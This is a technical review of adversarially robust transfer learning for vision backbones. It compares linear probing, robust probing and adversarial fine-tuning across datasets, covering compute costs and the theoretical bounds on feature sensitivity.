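The accounting probably understates how much full fine-tuning inherits from robust pretraining. Training on clean images does nothing to keep features robust, whereas adversarial training penalises the loss of robustness, so more of it may survive. In Hua and colleagues' own experiments, end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech256 reached 49.13% from the robust Swin-B and 34.77% from a standard one. Robust pretraining therefore added about 14 points, far more than 0.16.

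### Predicting when a probe beats full fine-tuning

Since a robust probe wins on some datasets and loses badly on others, it would be useful to know which to expect. Hua and colleagues proposed a test that needs no attacks: compare a standard probe with ordinary full fine-tuning on clean images. They called the relative difference in clean accuracy "transferred accuracy", $a$, and the matching difference in robust accuracy after adversarial training "transferred robustness", $r$:

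$$a=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(LP_{\text{std}})-\mathrm{acc}(FT_{\text{std}})}{\mathrm{acc}(FT_{\text{std}})},\qquad r=\frac{\mathrm{rob}(LP_{\text{adv}})-\mathrm{rob}(FT_{\text{adv}})}{\mathrm{rob}(FT_{\text{adv}})}.$$

$LP$ means training only the head, $FT$ means training all the weights, and the subscripts show whether training is clean or adversarial. For Swin-B on Caltech256, $a$ is $(85.01-87.89)/87.89$, or about −0.03, and $r$ is $(54.47-49.13)/49.13$, or about 0.11. The standard probe therefore nearly matches full fine-tuning on clean images, and the robust probe beats adversarial full fine-tuning under attack. Both probes do worse relative to full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where $a$ is about −0.08 and $r$ is about −0.37.

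Hua and colleagues trained 51 models with various settings across the five datasets and found a correlation of 0.896 between $a$ and $r$. As $a$ approached or passed zero, $r$ became positive.

That correlation rests on fewer independent observations than there are points in the plot, because Hua and colleagues paired every full fine-tuning run with every probing run on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, five runs of one kind and six of the other became 30 points. They also matched the training settings across $a$ and $r$, so a learning rate that works poorly for full fine-tuning can lower both denominators and raise both ratios. The rule is plausible, but they tested it on only five datasets.

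It also only predicts when a probe alone will beat end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning. On CUB-200 and both CIFAR datasets, the probe alone did worse than end-to-end fine-tuning, but the two-stage recipe still did better.

### How much the second stage adds

If the two-stage model is about as robust as the probe it started from, its gain over end-to-end fine-tuning comes from the probe, and stopping after the first stage would have been enough. If it beats both the probe and end-to-end fine-tuning, the starting head has made fine-tuning work better. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under PGD-10 at 8/255. The last column gives the best result from any single-stage method that Hua and colleagues ran.

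| Dataset | End-to-end, random head | Robust probe alone | Two-stage recipe | Best single stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.12 | 37.30 | 60.85 | 59.12 (all weights) |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.62 | 25.46 | 37.38 | 36.72 (bias tuning) |
| Caltech256 | 49.13 | 54.47 | 55.42 | 54.47 (probe) |
| CUB-200 | 31.55 | 24.56 | 32.03 | 31.55 (all weights) |
| Stanford Dogs | 24.79 | 45.45 | 45.57 | 45.45 (probe) |

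The recipe gained most on Caltech256 and Dogs, and the probe alone accounts for nearly all of that gain. The second stage added 0.95 points on Caltech256 and 0.12 on Dogs. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the second stage helped more on Caltech256, raising robust accuracy from 65.7% to 70.4%.

The other three datasets are better evidence that the starting head matters during fine-tuning. The two-stage model beat both alternatives in robust accuracy, by 1.73 points on CIFAR-10, 1.76 on CIFAR-100 and 0.48 on CUB-200, and clean accuracy rose as well. But the gains are small and the paper gives no error bars, so the CUB-200 gain in particular could be noise.

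The recipe's average gain is 6.2 points over end-to-end fine-tuning, but only 0.8 points over the best single stage on each dataset. The second comparison somewhat favours the single stages, because the best one was picked after seeing the test results. Still, most of the 6.2-point gain comes from two datasets where end-to-end fine-tuning did badly.

### The result on Stanford Dogs

The Dogs dataset alone accounts for about two thirds of the average gain from probing before full fine-tuning. Without it, the average gain in robust accuracy falls from 6.2 points to 2.6, and the gain in clean accuracy falls from 7.7 to 3.2. The paper's headline gain of 2.44 points, which also covers the three second stages that take less compute, falls to 0.70.

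On Dogs, the probe reached 91.55% clean accuracy and end-to-end fine-tuning only 65.85%. This is probably because Dogs overlaps with ImageNet, so the pretrained features already separate its classes. A probe uses those features as they are, while end-to-end fine-tuning can damage them. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how the two methods compare on tasks with new classes.

The second stage also seems to have left the model almost unchanged. The two-stage model and the probe alone have the same clean accuracy, 91.55%, and the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack at both budgets:

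| Trained part and starting head | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, random head | 42.5 | 20.1 |
| Robust probe alone | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| All weights, robust probe | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Adapters, random head | 68.5 | 36.3 |
| Adapters, robust probe | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| LoRA, random head | 63.3 | 32.4 |
| LoRA, robust probe | 74.3 | 38.4 |
| Biases, random head | 67.3 | 35.9 |
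| Biases, robust probe | 74.8 | 38.2 |

The training procedure makes this possible. The second stage used a very low learning rate on Dogs, and Hua and colleagues kept the epoch that did best on validation images. If further training did not help, they would keep an epoch close to the starting point. This selection also means that the two-stage recipe should rarely end up much worse than the linear probe it starts from.

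At 8/255, the budget used in training, the probed model did poorly without fine-tuning, and all three lighter methods beat it even with a random head. Hua and colleagues attribute the probe's weakness at 8/255 to the backbone's pretraining at only 4/255, which fits their account of inherited robustness. By the same reasoning, adversarial fine-tuning would be expected to help here, and the lighter methods gained between 6 and 8 points over the probe.

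The recipe's gain over end-to-end fine-tuning also depends on the attack. At 8/255 it is 20.8 points under PGD-10 but 10.8 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Switching to AutoAttack lowers the probe's score by 14.6 points and the end-to-end model's by only 4.7. On CIFAR-10, the probe similarly drops from 37.30% to 26.6% and end-to-end fine-tuning from 59.12% to 54.9%. PGD-10 therefore seems to overstate the robustness of models with a frozen backbone, and of two-stage models that stay close to one.

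In these results, a random head did serious harm only when training could change the whole backbone. Under PGD-10 on Dogs, adapters with a random head reached 42.24%, compared with 45.45% for the probe and 24.79% for full fine-tuning with a random head. This fits feature distortion, which can occur only if training can change the features. It also fits ordinary overfitting, since full fine-tuning adjusts tens of millions of weights using about 11,000 photographs. Robust accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

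### When a probed head lowers robustness

On CUB-200, the robust probe helped full fine-tuning slightly but made all three lightweight methods less robust under PGD-10. Each cell gives the result in percent with a random head, then with a robust probe.

| Second stage | Clean | PGD-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 70.83 → 74.28 | 31.55 → 32.03 | 49.7 → 52.1 |
| Adapters | 59.67 → 64.20 | 26.73 → 25.22 | 40.3 → 40.6 |
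| LoRA | 64.74 → 68.88 | 29.65 → 26.77 | 44.7 → 44.6 |
| Biases | 66.69 → 68.14 | 29.88 → 25.70 | 46.2 → 43.5 |

Clean accuracy rose in every case, so the probed models learned the bird classes better but were less robust to the attack. The probe alone had only 24.56% robust accuracy, and the three lightweight methods ended within about 2 points of it. Staying this close to the probed starting point helps on Dogs but hurts on CUB-200. Under AutoAttack at the smaller budget, only bias tuning clearly lost robust accuracy. Probing may therefore do harm mostly at 8/255, which exceeds the budget used to pretrain the backbone.

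The initialization of the probed runs makes the LoRA and adapter results harder to interpret. LoRA adds a correction $BA$ to a frozen weight matrix. Usually $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so the correction is zero at first but can grow. Hua and colleagues say they set both matrices to zero for the probed runs. The gradient for each matrix is proportional to the other, so with both at zero neither would ever change, and only the head would train. Adapters with both layers at zero have nearly the same problem.

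The code must have differed from this description in at least some runs, because LoRA after a robust probe reached 58.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.30% for the probe alone. The initialization may still explain the cases where LoRA ended close to the probe, such as Caltech256, where LoRA reached 54.50% and the probe 54.47%, with identical clean accuracy. Bias tuning avoids the problem because it adds no modules, but it lost the most on CUB-200, 4.2 points, so the loss is not just an artefact of the zero matrices.

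### Learning rates and training length

The probed and random-head runs also differed in learning rate. Hua and colleagues searched rates between 0.0001 and 0.005 for full fine-tuning from a random head, and extended the search down to 0.00001 for the probed runs. The probed run used a rate below the random-head range only on Dogs, where it used 0.00005. On the other four datasets it used 0.0001, which the random-head search also included. The random-head runs did best at 0.0005 on all five datasets.

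So the search was fair on four of the five datasets, but the probed runs still trained at a fifth of the random-head learning rate there, and at a tenth on Dogs. A lower rate moves the backbone less, whatever the starting head. One can see the lower rate as part of how the recipe works, because it is practical with a head already trained on the classes, whereas a random head needs a higher rate to learn them at all. Hua and colleagues report this benefit for adapters on Dogs, where the random-head run overfitted, while the probed run used a smaller rate and its loss kept falling.

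A direct control would train a random head at a high learning rate and the backbone at a low one. If that matched the two-stage recipe (LP-FT), the probing stage would be unnecessary. Kumar and colleagues tried this without attacks in 2022 and recovered about half of LP-FT's advantage on Living-17. Hua and colleagues report no such run for adversarial fine-tuning.

The probed runs also trained for longer in total, because the probe was followed by fine-tuning of the usual length. The experiments did not test longer training from a random head. It might not have closed the gap, because adversarial training overfits easily and the best epoch was already chosen by validation.

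### A 2025 rerun on Dogs

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, appear to be the only other group to have tested RoLI against a random head. They mainly study whether the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step as large as the whole budget, can replace PGD in adversarial fine-tuning. They tested RoLI only on Dogs, with a robust Swin-B from the public collection that Hua and colleagues used.

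They report that it raised robust accuracy by 23.64 points at 4/255 and 11.70 points at 8/255. Each gain is the average robust accuracy of four versions of the recipe, which use PGD or FGSM in each stage, minus that of the better of two end-to-end runs. With PGD throughout, the gains are slightly larger, at 25.36 and 12.08 points. The table shows the PGD runs, with the percentage for clean accuracy followed by that for robust accuracy under PGD-10. Each model was trained and tested at the same perturbation budget.

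| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, random head | 69.11 / 39.28 | 65.28 / 24.48 |
| Robust probe alone | 91.47 / 68.96 | 88.02 / 34.15 |
| Two-stage recipe | 89.39 / 64.64 | 86.15 / 36.56 |
| Bias tuning, random head | 89.34 / 66.93 | 86.19 / 37.18 |

In the rerun, the recipe again beat end-to-end fine-tuning on Dogs by a wide margin, and most of the gain again came from the probe. The second stage lowered robust accuracy by 4.3 points and clean accuracy by 2.1 points at 4/255, but raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points at 8/255. Bias tuning from a random head, which takes only one stage, did slightly better than the two-stage recipe at both budgets.

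At 8/255 the gain is a little over half the 20.78 points that Hua and colleagues found. The end-to-end results agree closely, at 24.48% and 24.79%, so the difference comes from the probes, which reached 34.15% here and 45.45% in their work. The two groups used different optimisers and learning rates, and the 11-point gap between two robust probes on the same kind of backbone shows how sensitive the probing stage is to such choices.

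The rerun shares two weaknesses with the original. It uses the same dataset, which overlaps with ImageNet, and the second stage again started at a lower learning rate (0.005, compared with a default of 0.05). Zhao and Bagchi also report each model's results from the epoch where it was most robust on the test set, which makes all the figures a little optimistic.

Their other experiments are a broader check on the idea of inherited robustness. With Swin-B at 8/255, a robust probe alone beat end-to-end fine-tuning on Caltech256 and Dogs and lost on both CIFAR sets, as Hua and colleagues had found. It also lost on a dataset of flowers, by 41.63% to 48.43%. On Caltech256 they varied the budget used for both training and testing:

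| Budget | End-to-end, random head | Robust probe alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 72.21 | 80.17 |
| 4/255 | 64.52 | 71.41 |
| 8/255 | 50.42 | 53.43 |
| 16/255 | 34.45 | 31.07 |

The probe's lead shrank from 8 points at 2/255 to 3 points at 8/255, and by 16/255 the probe had fallen behind. One would expect this if a probe mostly reuses robustness from pretraining at 4/255. The frozen features are not robust enough against larger attacks, so training the backbone helps there.

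The two groups' results agree less well for ViT-B, the second architecture they both used. On Caltech256 at 8/255, Hua and colleagues found that linear probing beat end-to-end fine-tuning by 48.22% to 36.68%, while Zhao and Bagchi found the two almost level, at 46.36% and 46.15%. Most of the disagreement is in the end-to-end result, which suggests that Hua and colleagues' baseline was poorly tuned for ViT-B. This doesn't affect their RoLI results, because they ran RoLI only on Swin-B, where the two groups' end-to-end figures differ by at most about a point on the four datasets they share.

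Other work from 2025 includes related experiments but does not settle the comparison. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* benchmarked linear probing and full fine-tuning as alternatives, not in sequence. *BIRD* (2025), a paper on transferring properties such as robustness between models, includes probing followed by full fine-tuning of a robust backbone among its baselines, but it describes the second stage only as full-model fine-tuning, which may not be adversarial. The evidence for the small gains on CUB-200 and the CIFAR sets, which the probe alone cannot explain, therefore still comes from one group's experiments with one robust backbone.

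## Standard probe or robust probe: accuracy, robustness and cost

A standard probe adds about 5% to the training time of end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning, while a robust probe nearly doubles it. The robust probe is therefore worth the extra time only if it gives a clearly better result after the second stage. All the measurements in this section come from robust backbones, except those for CLIP and one network trained from scratch.

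### How a head can make frozen features more robust

Linear probing cannot change how far an attack moves the features, but it can change how much those movements affect the class scores. If $w_k$ is the head's list of weights for class $k$, an attack $\delta$ changes the lead of the correct class $c$ over class $k$ by

$$(w_c-w_k)^\top\big(h(x+\delta)-h(x)\big).$$

The frozen backbone determines how a given attack changes the features, and the head determines how much weight each feature gets. Robust probing gives less weight to features that an attack can easily change, even if they are useful on clean images.

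For example, suppose one feature favours the correct class by 3 units but an attack can shift it by 4, while a second favours the correct class by 2 units and can be shifted by only 1. A head that relies on the first feature has a larger lead on clean images, but only a head that relies on the second still favours the correct class under attack, by 1 unit. If an attack can erase the lead from every useful feature, no head will be robust, which is the difficulty with robust probes on standard backbones.

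In their 2023 experiments, Hua and colleagues trained standard and robust probes on two robust backbones. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, both in percent and after probing alone.

| Backbone and dataset | Standard probe | Robust probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, Caltech256 | 85.01 / 47.10 | 81.79 / 54.47 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 90.33 / 21.91 | 84.16 / 37.30 |
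| ViT-B, Caltech256 | 82.85 / 32.72 | 79.35 / 48.22 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 89.57 / 19.87 | 84.42 / 35.81 |

The robust probe gained about 15 points of robust accuracy in three cases and 7 in the fourth, and lost 3 to 6 points of clean accuracy.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) found a much smaller difference in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* They compared the two probes on CIFAR-10 with four robust ResNet-18 backbones, each pretrained by a different method. The robust probe raised robust accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Their backbones had trained on CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, the budget used in the test, whereas Hua and colleagues' backbones had trained on ImageNet at 4/255. A robust probe may therefore add less when the backbone's pretraining already matches the new task and the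 attack.

### Results after adversarial fine-tuning

Hua and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the robust Swin-B on two datasets, starting from either a standard or a robust probe. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, both in percent.

| Dataset and second stage | Random head | Standard probe | Robust probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256, all weights | 77.35 / 49.13 | 83.23 / 52.85 | 83.78 / 55.42 |
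| Caltech256, biases | 79.50 / 52.43 | 82.93 / 52.93 | 81.78 / 54.49 |
| Caltech256, adapters | 80.24 / 52.73 | 82.72 / 53.01 | 81.74 / 54.32 |
| Caltech256, LoRA | 77.02 / 50.25 | 82.87 / 51.47 | 81.79 / 54.50 |
| CIFAR-10, all weights | 93.02 / 59.12 | 93.34 / 59.34 | 94.18 / 60.85 |
| CIFAR-10, biases | 90.25 / 56.94 | 93.34 / 58.12 | 91.83 / 58.39 |
| CIFAR-10, adapters | 90.23 / 55.70 | 90.08 / 55.19 | 90.31 / 55.69 |
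| CIFAR-10, LoRA | 90.02 / 56.88 | 90.71 / 58.17 | 92.23 / 58.62 |

With full fine-tuning on Caltech256, the standard probe raised clean accuracy by 5.88 points and robust accuracy by 3.72 points over a random head. The robust probe, which takes more compute, raised them by 6.43 and 6.29 points. The standard probe therefore achieved about nine tenths of the robust probe's clean gain and three fifths of its robust gain. On CIFAR-10, it achieved only about a quarter of the clean gain (0.32 of 1.16 points) and an eighth of the robust gain (0.22 of 1.73).

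These shares are rough, especially on CIFAR-10, where the gains are small and the paper gives no error bars. They also depend on the fine-tuning method used in the second stage. With bias tuning, the standard probe captured about a quarter of the robust gain on Caltech256 and four fifths on CIFAR-10, the reverse of the pattern for full fine-tuning. The ranking is more consistent, as the standard probe beat the random head in robust accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons and the robust probe beat the standard probe in all eight.

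The second stage, full fine-tuning, removes most of the difference between the two probes. The robust probe's lead in robust accuracy falls from 15.4 points to 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 points to 2.6 on Caltech256. On clean images, the standard probe starts 6.2 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 ahead on Caltech256, but ends slightly behind on both.

This fits the theory of feature distortion, in which the backbone changes more when the head makes larger errors at the start of fine-tuning. In adversarial fine-tuning, the relevant errors are those on attacked images. A standard probe makes more of these errors than a robust probe, so the backbone probably changes more before the head has adapted to the attack. But Hua and colleagues did not measure how much the features changed in these runs. They also list the chosen learning rates for the random-head and robust-probe runs but not for the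 standard-probe runs, so a difference in learning rate could explain part of the gap.

On Caltech256, the robust probe alone had higher robust accuracy (54.47%) than full adversarial fine-tuning from a standard probe (52.85%). Someone with enough compute to use PGD attacks in only one stage might therefore do better to use them when training the head. This holds only when the frozen features already suit the task, which they don't on CIFAR-10. It may also depend on the attack, because PGD-10 seems to overestimate the robustness of frozen backbones and the paper gives no AutoAttack results for the standard-probe runs.

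In the published comparison, the clean accuracy of 93.34% for bias tuning from a standard probe on CIFAR-10 is probably a copying error, because it repeats the figure for full fine-tuning. The paper also lists this result as 0.04 points below the robust probe's, which would make it 91.79%. The other differences in the comparison match the main results.

Hua and colleagues also report in the text that the standard probe lowered robustness by an average of 2.48 points "across three datasets", but their table covers only two. On those two, the average loss is 2.04 points for full fine-tuning and 1.40 across all four methods. The 2.48 figure may include a third dataset that they left out of the table.

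### Logistic regression as a third option

Hua and colleagues also trained a head by logistic regression, using the library scikit-learn. This is close to a standard probe, because a linear head trained with the usual classification loss is a form of logistic regression. The practical difference is that scikit-learn fits the head to features computed once, whereas a standard probe usually recomputes them in every epoch, often from different random crops of the images.

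Hua and colleagues compared logistic regression, the standard probe and the robust probe with a random head on Stanford Dogs, using one RTX A6000 graphics card. Before fine-tuning, clean accuracy was 92.08% with logistic regression, 92.75% with the standard probe and 91.55% with the robust probe. They plotted robust accuracy after fine-tuning against training time but did not give the values. They report that logistic regression and the standard probe both improved robustness over a random head with little extra training time, and that the robust probe gave the best results but took longest.

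The three heads differ by only 1.2 points in clean accuracy, so that difference cannot explain why the robust probe did best. However, Dogs overlaps with ImageNet, so the comparison is weak evidence about new tasks, and logistic regression might do less well on a dataset like Aircraft.

### Why freezing the backbone saves so little

In 2025, Zhao and Bagchi timed each procedure with a robust Swin-B on one A100 GPU, training for 40 epochs on Caltech256. A standard probe took 0.71 hours, a robust probe 11.98 hours and end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning 13.50 hours. Probing and then fine-tuning therefore takes about 14.2 hours with a standard probe and 25.5 with a robust one. If the gain in Hua and colleagues' experiments carried over to this setting, the robust probe would add about 2.6 points of robust accuracy for the extra 11.3 hours of training.

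A robust probe trains only the head, but most of its training time goes into generating adversarial images, which takes the same computation whether or not the backbone is also training.

A rough count of the work explains the timings. Take one forward pass through the backbone as one unit. Carrying gradients back to the pixels costs about one more unit, and computing the gradients for the backbone's weights costs about another. Then, for each batch:

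- Every attack step costs 2 units, one forward and one back to the pixels. PGD-7 therefore costs 14 units, and a one-step attack costs 2.
- Updating all the weights costs 3 units.
- Updating only the head costs about 1 unit, because the gradients never have to go back through the backbone.

| Procedure | Attack | Update | Total units | Measured hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
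| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.26 |
| Robust probe, one-step attack | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Full adversarial fine-tuning, one-step attack | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.86 |
| Robust probe, PGD-7 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 11.98 |
| Full adversarial fine-tuning, PGD-7 | 14 | 3 | 17 | 13.50 |

The measured times are all between 0.71 and 0.80 hours per unit, so this simple count is quite accurate. Freezing the backbone always saves about 2 units, or 1.5 hours. This cuts the time by two thirds for ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 11% with PGD-7.

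At the same speed, one pass of the training set through the backbone would take about a minute, and logistic regression needs roughly one such pass before fitting the head.

### One-step attacks in both stages

Since the attack takes most of the computation, a faster attack saves far more computation than training fewer weights. Zhao and Bagchi replaced PGD-7 with FGSM, the one-step attack, in one or both stages of the recipe, using the robust Swin-B on Stanford Dogs. The accuracy columns show clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under PGD-10, in percent, with the same perturbation budget in training and testing.

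| Probing stage | Fine-tuning stage | 4/255 | 8/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | PGD | 89.39 / 64.64 | 86.15 / 36.56 | 749 |
| PGD | FGSM | 89.32 / 64.63 | 87.06 / 35.47 | 465 |
| FGSM | PGD | 90.02 / 65.73 | 86.38 / 37.35 | about 466 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 89.50 / 64.56 | 88.11 / 35.34 | 182 |

Using FGSM in both stages cut the training time by three quarters. It lowered robust accuracy by 0.08 points at 4/255 and by 1.22 at 8/255, while clean accuracy rose slightly. The two-stage run took less than half as long as end-to-end fine-tuning with PGD, which took 397 minutes on the same dataset.

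FGSM probing followed by PGD fine-tuning gave the highest robust accuracy at both budgets, but only by about a point over using PGD for both stages. On Caltech256, this combination would take about 15.8 hours, 1.6 more than with a standard probe, which weakens the argument against robust probes based on training time. But Zhao and Bagchi did not include a standard probe in the comparison, so it is unclear how much the extra 1.6 hours would improve robust accuracy.

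Results for the probes alone suggest that using FGSM instead of PGD loses little robustness in the first stage. Across five datasets with Swin-B, FGSM probes were at most 0.7 points less robust than PGD probes at 4/255, and 0.8 to 2.7 points less robust at 8/255. The two probes also scored similarly under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 Dogs images, with 54.3% at 4/255 and 25.2% at 8/255 for FGSM, compared with 52.8% and 26.3% for PGD.

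The usual objection to FGSM is catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the one-step attack but loses almost all its robustness to stronger ones. This happened when Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Caltech256 at 8/255. By the end of training, its robust accuracy under PGD-10 was close to zero.

Full fine-tuning of a robust Swin-B with FGSM was stable at 8/255 but began to overfit at 12/255, while linear probing of the same model remained stable even at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that restricting the trainable weights helps by limiting how much the features can change.

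The stability of full fine-tuning has been attributed to the robust pretrained weights, so it may not extend to a standard backbone. With a standard backbone, FGSM in the second stage could bring back catastrophic overfitting, and anyone trying it would need to test the model with a stronger attack throughout training.

### Heads made from class names

Models trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, can avoid a randomly initialized head without probing. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which puts each class name into phrases such as "a photo of a dog", encodes the phrases with the model's text encoder, and uses the average encoding for each class as its weights in the head.

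Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, adversarially fine-tuned a standard CLIP backbone on a million captioned web images, keeping the text encoder frozen. They then classified images from 14 other datasets using only the class names. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.05% to 37.74%, while clean accuracy fell from 62.03% to 55.84%. The attack budget was only 1/255, and they did not compare text-derived heads with random ones. The quality of a text-derived head also depends on how well CLIP can already recognize the classes. Before fine-tuning, CLIP's clean accuracy was 82.04% on Caltech256 but only 20.16% on FGVC-Aircraft, so a text-derived head for FGVC-Aircraft would start with large errors even without an attack.

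## The case that the backbone must already be robust

A linear probe can be only as robust as the frozen features allow, and standard features are mostly not robust to adversarial attacks. Hua and colleagues concluded that adversarial transfer learning needs a robust backbone. If they are right, probing first helps little when the backbone is standard. Their evidence is strong for frozen backbones but much weaker for backbones that are later fine-tuned.

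### Robust probes on standard backbones

In 2023, Hua and colleagues trained robust probes on three standard backbones: a ViT-B and a Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet, and a ViT-B from CLIP. They also adversarially fine-tuned the same three end to end, and repeated both methods with robust backbones. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, in percent.

| Backbone | CIFAR-10, robust probe | CIFAR-10, end-to-end | Caltech256, robust probe | Caltech256, end-to-end |
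|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, standard | 52.99 / 0.21 | 87.91 / 50.45 | 53.80 / 0.50 | 52.82 / 25.91 |
| ViT-B, standard (CLIP) | 74.88 / 0.00 | 78.53 / 45.26 | 26.06 / 0.54 | 37.16 / 5.29 |
| Swin-B, standard | 42.13 / 1.62 | 87.54 / 51.79 | 25.92 / 0.60 | 62.71 / 34.77 |
| ViT-B, robust | 84.42 / 35.81 | 89.32 / 51.62 | 79.35 / 48.22 | 71.01 / 36.68 |
| Swin-B, robust | 84.16 / 37.30 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 77.35 / 49.13 |

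No robust probe on a standard backbone got above 1.62% accuracy under attack. A model that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would score 10%, with or without an attack. On robust backbones, the same procedure reached between 36% and 54%.

Training on attacked images also seems to have lowered these heads' accuracy on clean images. The robust probe on the standard Swin-B reached only 42.13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas a standard probe on a standard ResNet-50 reached 91.8% in Kumar and colleagues' 2022 experiments. Standard features can evidently separate the classes, but training did not produce a weighting of them that withstood the attack, so the head lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. On a standard backbone, a robust probe may therefore be a worse starting point than a standard probe, although it is the better one on a robust backbone.

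Training the whole network changes the results. On CIFAR-10, end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning brought the standard ViT-B to 50.45% robust accuracy, within 1.2 points of the robust ViT-B. The gap for Swin-B was 7.3 points. On Caltech256, the gaps were larger, at 10.8 points for ViT-B and 14.4 for Swin-B. CIFAR-10 has more than three times as many training images as Caltech256 and 88 times as many per class, so a robust backbone may matter most when data are scarce. CLIP was pretrained on more data than the ImageNet backbone but did worse on both datasets, so more pretraining data did not make up for the lack of robust pretraining, at least for ViT-B.

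### When most of the backbone stays fixed

Hua and colleagues asked whether a robust backbone is necessary for methods that train only a small part of the network, a narrower question than their paper's title suggests. They recommend full fine-tuning when no robust backbone is available.

On Caltech256, none of the lightweight methods passed 18.4% robust accuracy from a standard backbone, while all passed 45% from a robust one. The methods were adapters, LoRA, bias tuning and visual prompt tuning, which adds trainable tokens to each layer's input. On CIFAR-10, LoRA reached 47.7% from both standard ImageNet backbones, and the other three methods reached between 29% and 35%.

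The LoRA result shows that training a small number of weights inside the backbone can add a lot of robustness, although training only a new head adds almost none. It also makes the failures on Caltech256 look less like a fixed limit. Several of those runs never learned the task. LoRA on the standard Swin-B scored 0.29% on clean images and 0.28% under attack, bias tuning scored 1.44% on both, and LoRA on CLIP scored 4.86% on both. When an attack barely changes such low accuracy, the model is probably giving nearly every image the same label. This is an optimisation failure that a different learning rate or a weaker attack early in training might have prevented.

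Hua and colleagues also compared image gradients on Caltech256. An image gradient shows how strongly the loss responds to each pixel, and PGD follows it to build an attack. The gradients had visible structure related to the pictured object when the backbone was robust, and less of it when the backbone was standard, except after full fine-tuning. This fits the accuracy results, in which full fine-tuning also worked best from a standard backbone. The comparison relies on looking at example images, with no numerical measure of structure, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it. The result for full fine-tuning also counts against the strict claim that the backbone must already be robust, because it suggests that adversarial fine-tuning can give a standard backbone features like those of a robust one.

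### How feature sensitivity limits the damage from an attack

Nern, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out how the robustness of a linear head depends on the backbone beneath it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an attack $\delta$ can change the lead of class $c$ over class $k$ by no more than the length of $w_c-w_k$, the difference between the head's weights for the two classes, times the distance the features move. If the model assigns image $x$ to class $c$, the prediction therefore cannot change as long as

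$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{k\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_k(x)}{\|w_c-w_k\|_2}.$$

The left-hand side is the furthest an attack can push the features. The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from the image to the nearest boundary with another class. Making all the head's weights larger does not increase this distance, because it increases the lead and the length of $w_c-w_k$ by the same factor.

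A second theorem bounds the average harm an attack does to the loss. With probability at least $1-\rho$ over the choice of $n$ images,

$$L_{\text{adv}}-L \;\le\; C_1\,M(W)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|h(x_i+\delta)-h(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}} .$$

Here $L$ is the expected loss on clean images, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the expected loss under the worst allowed attack, and $M(W)$ measures the size of the head's weights. The average in the middle is the backbone's adversarial sensitivity score, which needs no labels. The theorem assumes that:

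- The final layer is linear.
- The loss changes by at most $C_1$ times the change in the class scores. For the usual classification loss, $C_1$ is 2 and $M(W)$ is the length of the longest list of class weights.
- The loss always lies between 0 and $C_2$.
- The $n$ images are independent draws from the data, and the model is fixed before anyone draws them.

The theorem does not depend on how the backbone or the head was trained. The last term only covers the error from using a finite sample, and it shrinks as $n$ grows.

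### What the theory does not rule out

Both theorems guarantee that a model is robust if an attack barely moves its features, but neither implies that a model is vulnerable if its features move a lot. Suppose an attack can shift one feature by 100 units and another by 0.1. The sensitivity score is then about 100 and the bound is useless, but a head that ignores the first feature could still be robust if the second separates the classes well.

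Proving that no head can work would require showing that attacks make the classes' features overlap. If attacks can give a cat image and a dog image the same feature vector, no head can classify both correctly. A linear head also needs a flat boundary that separates all the feature vectors attacked cat images can have from all those attacked dog images can have. Nern and colleagues illustrate this requirement with a diagram but do not test whether standard backbones meet it.

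The main experiments used standard probes on two robust backbones, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 and attacked at 8/255, the other pretrained on ImageNet and attacked at 1/255. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes, and Intel Image contains photographs of landscapes and buildings. The last column is the share of images that met the condition in the first theorem. All values except the sensitivity score are percentages.

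| Pretraining data | New task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Guaranteed robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84 | 56.2 | 10.1 |
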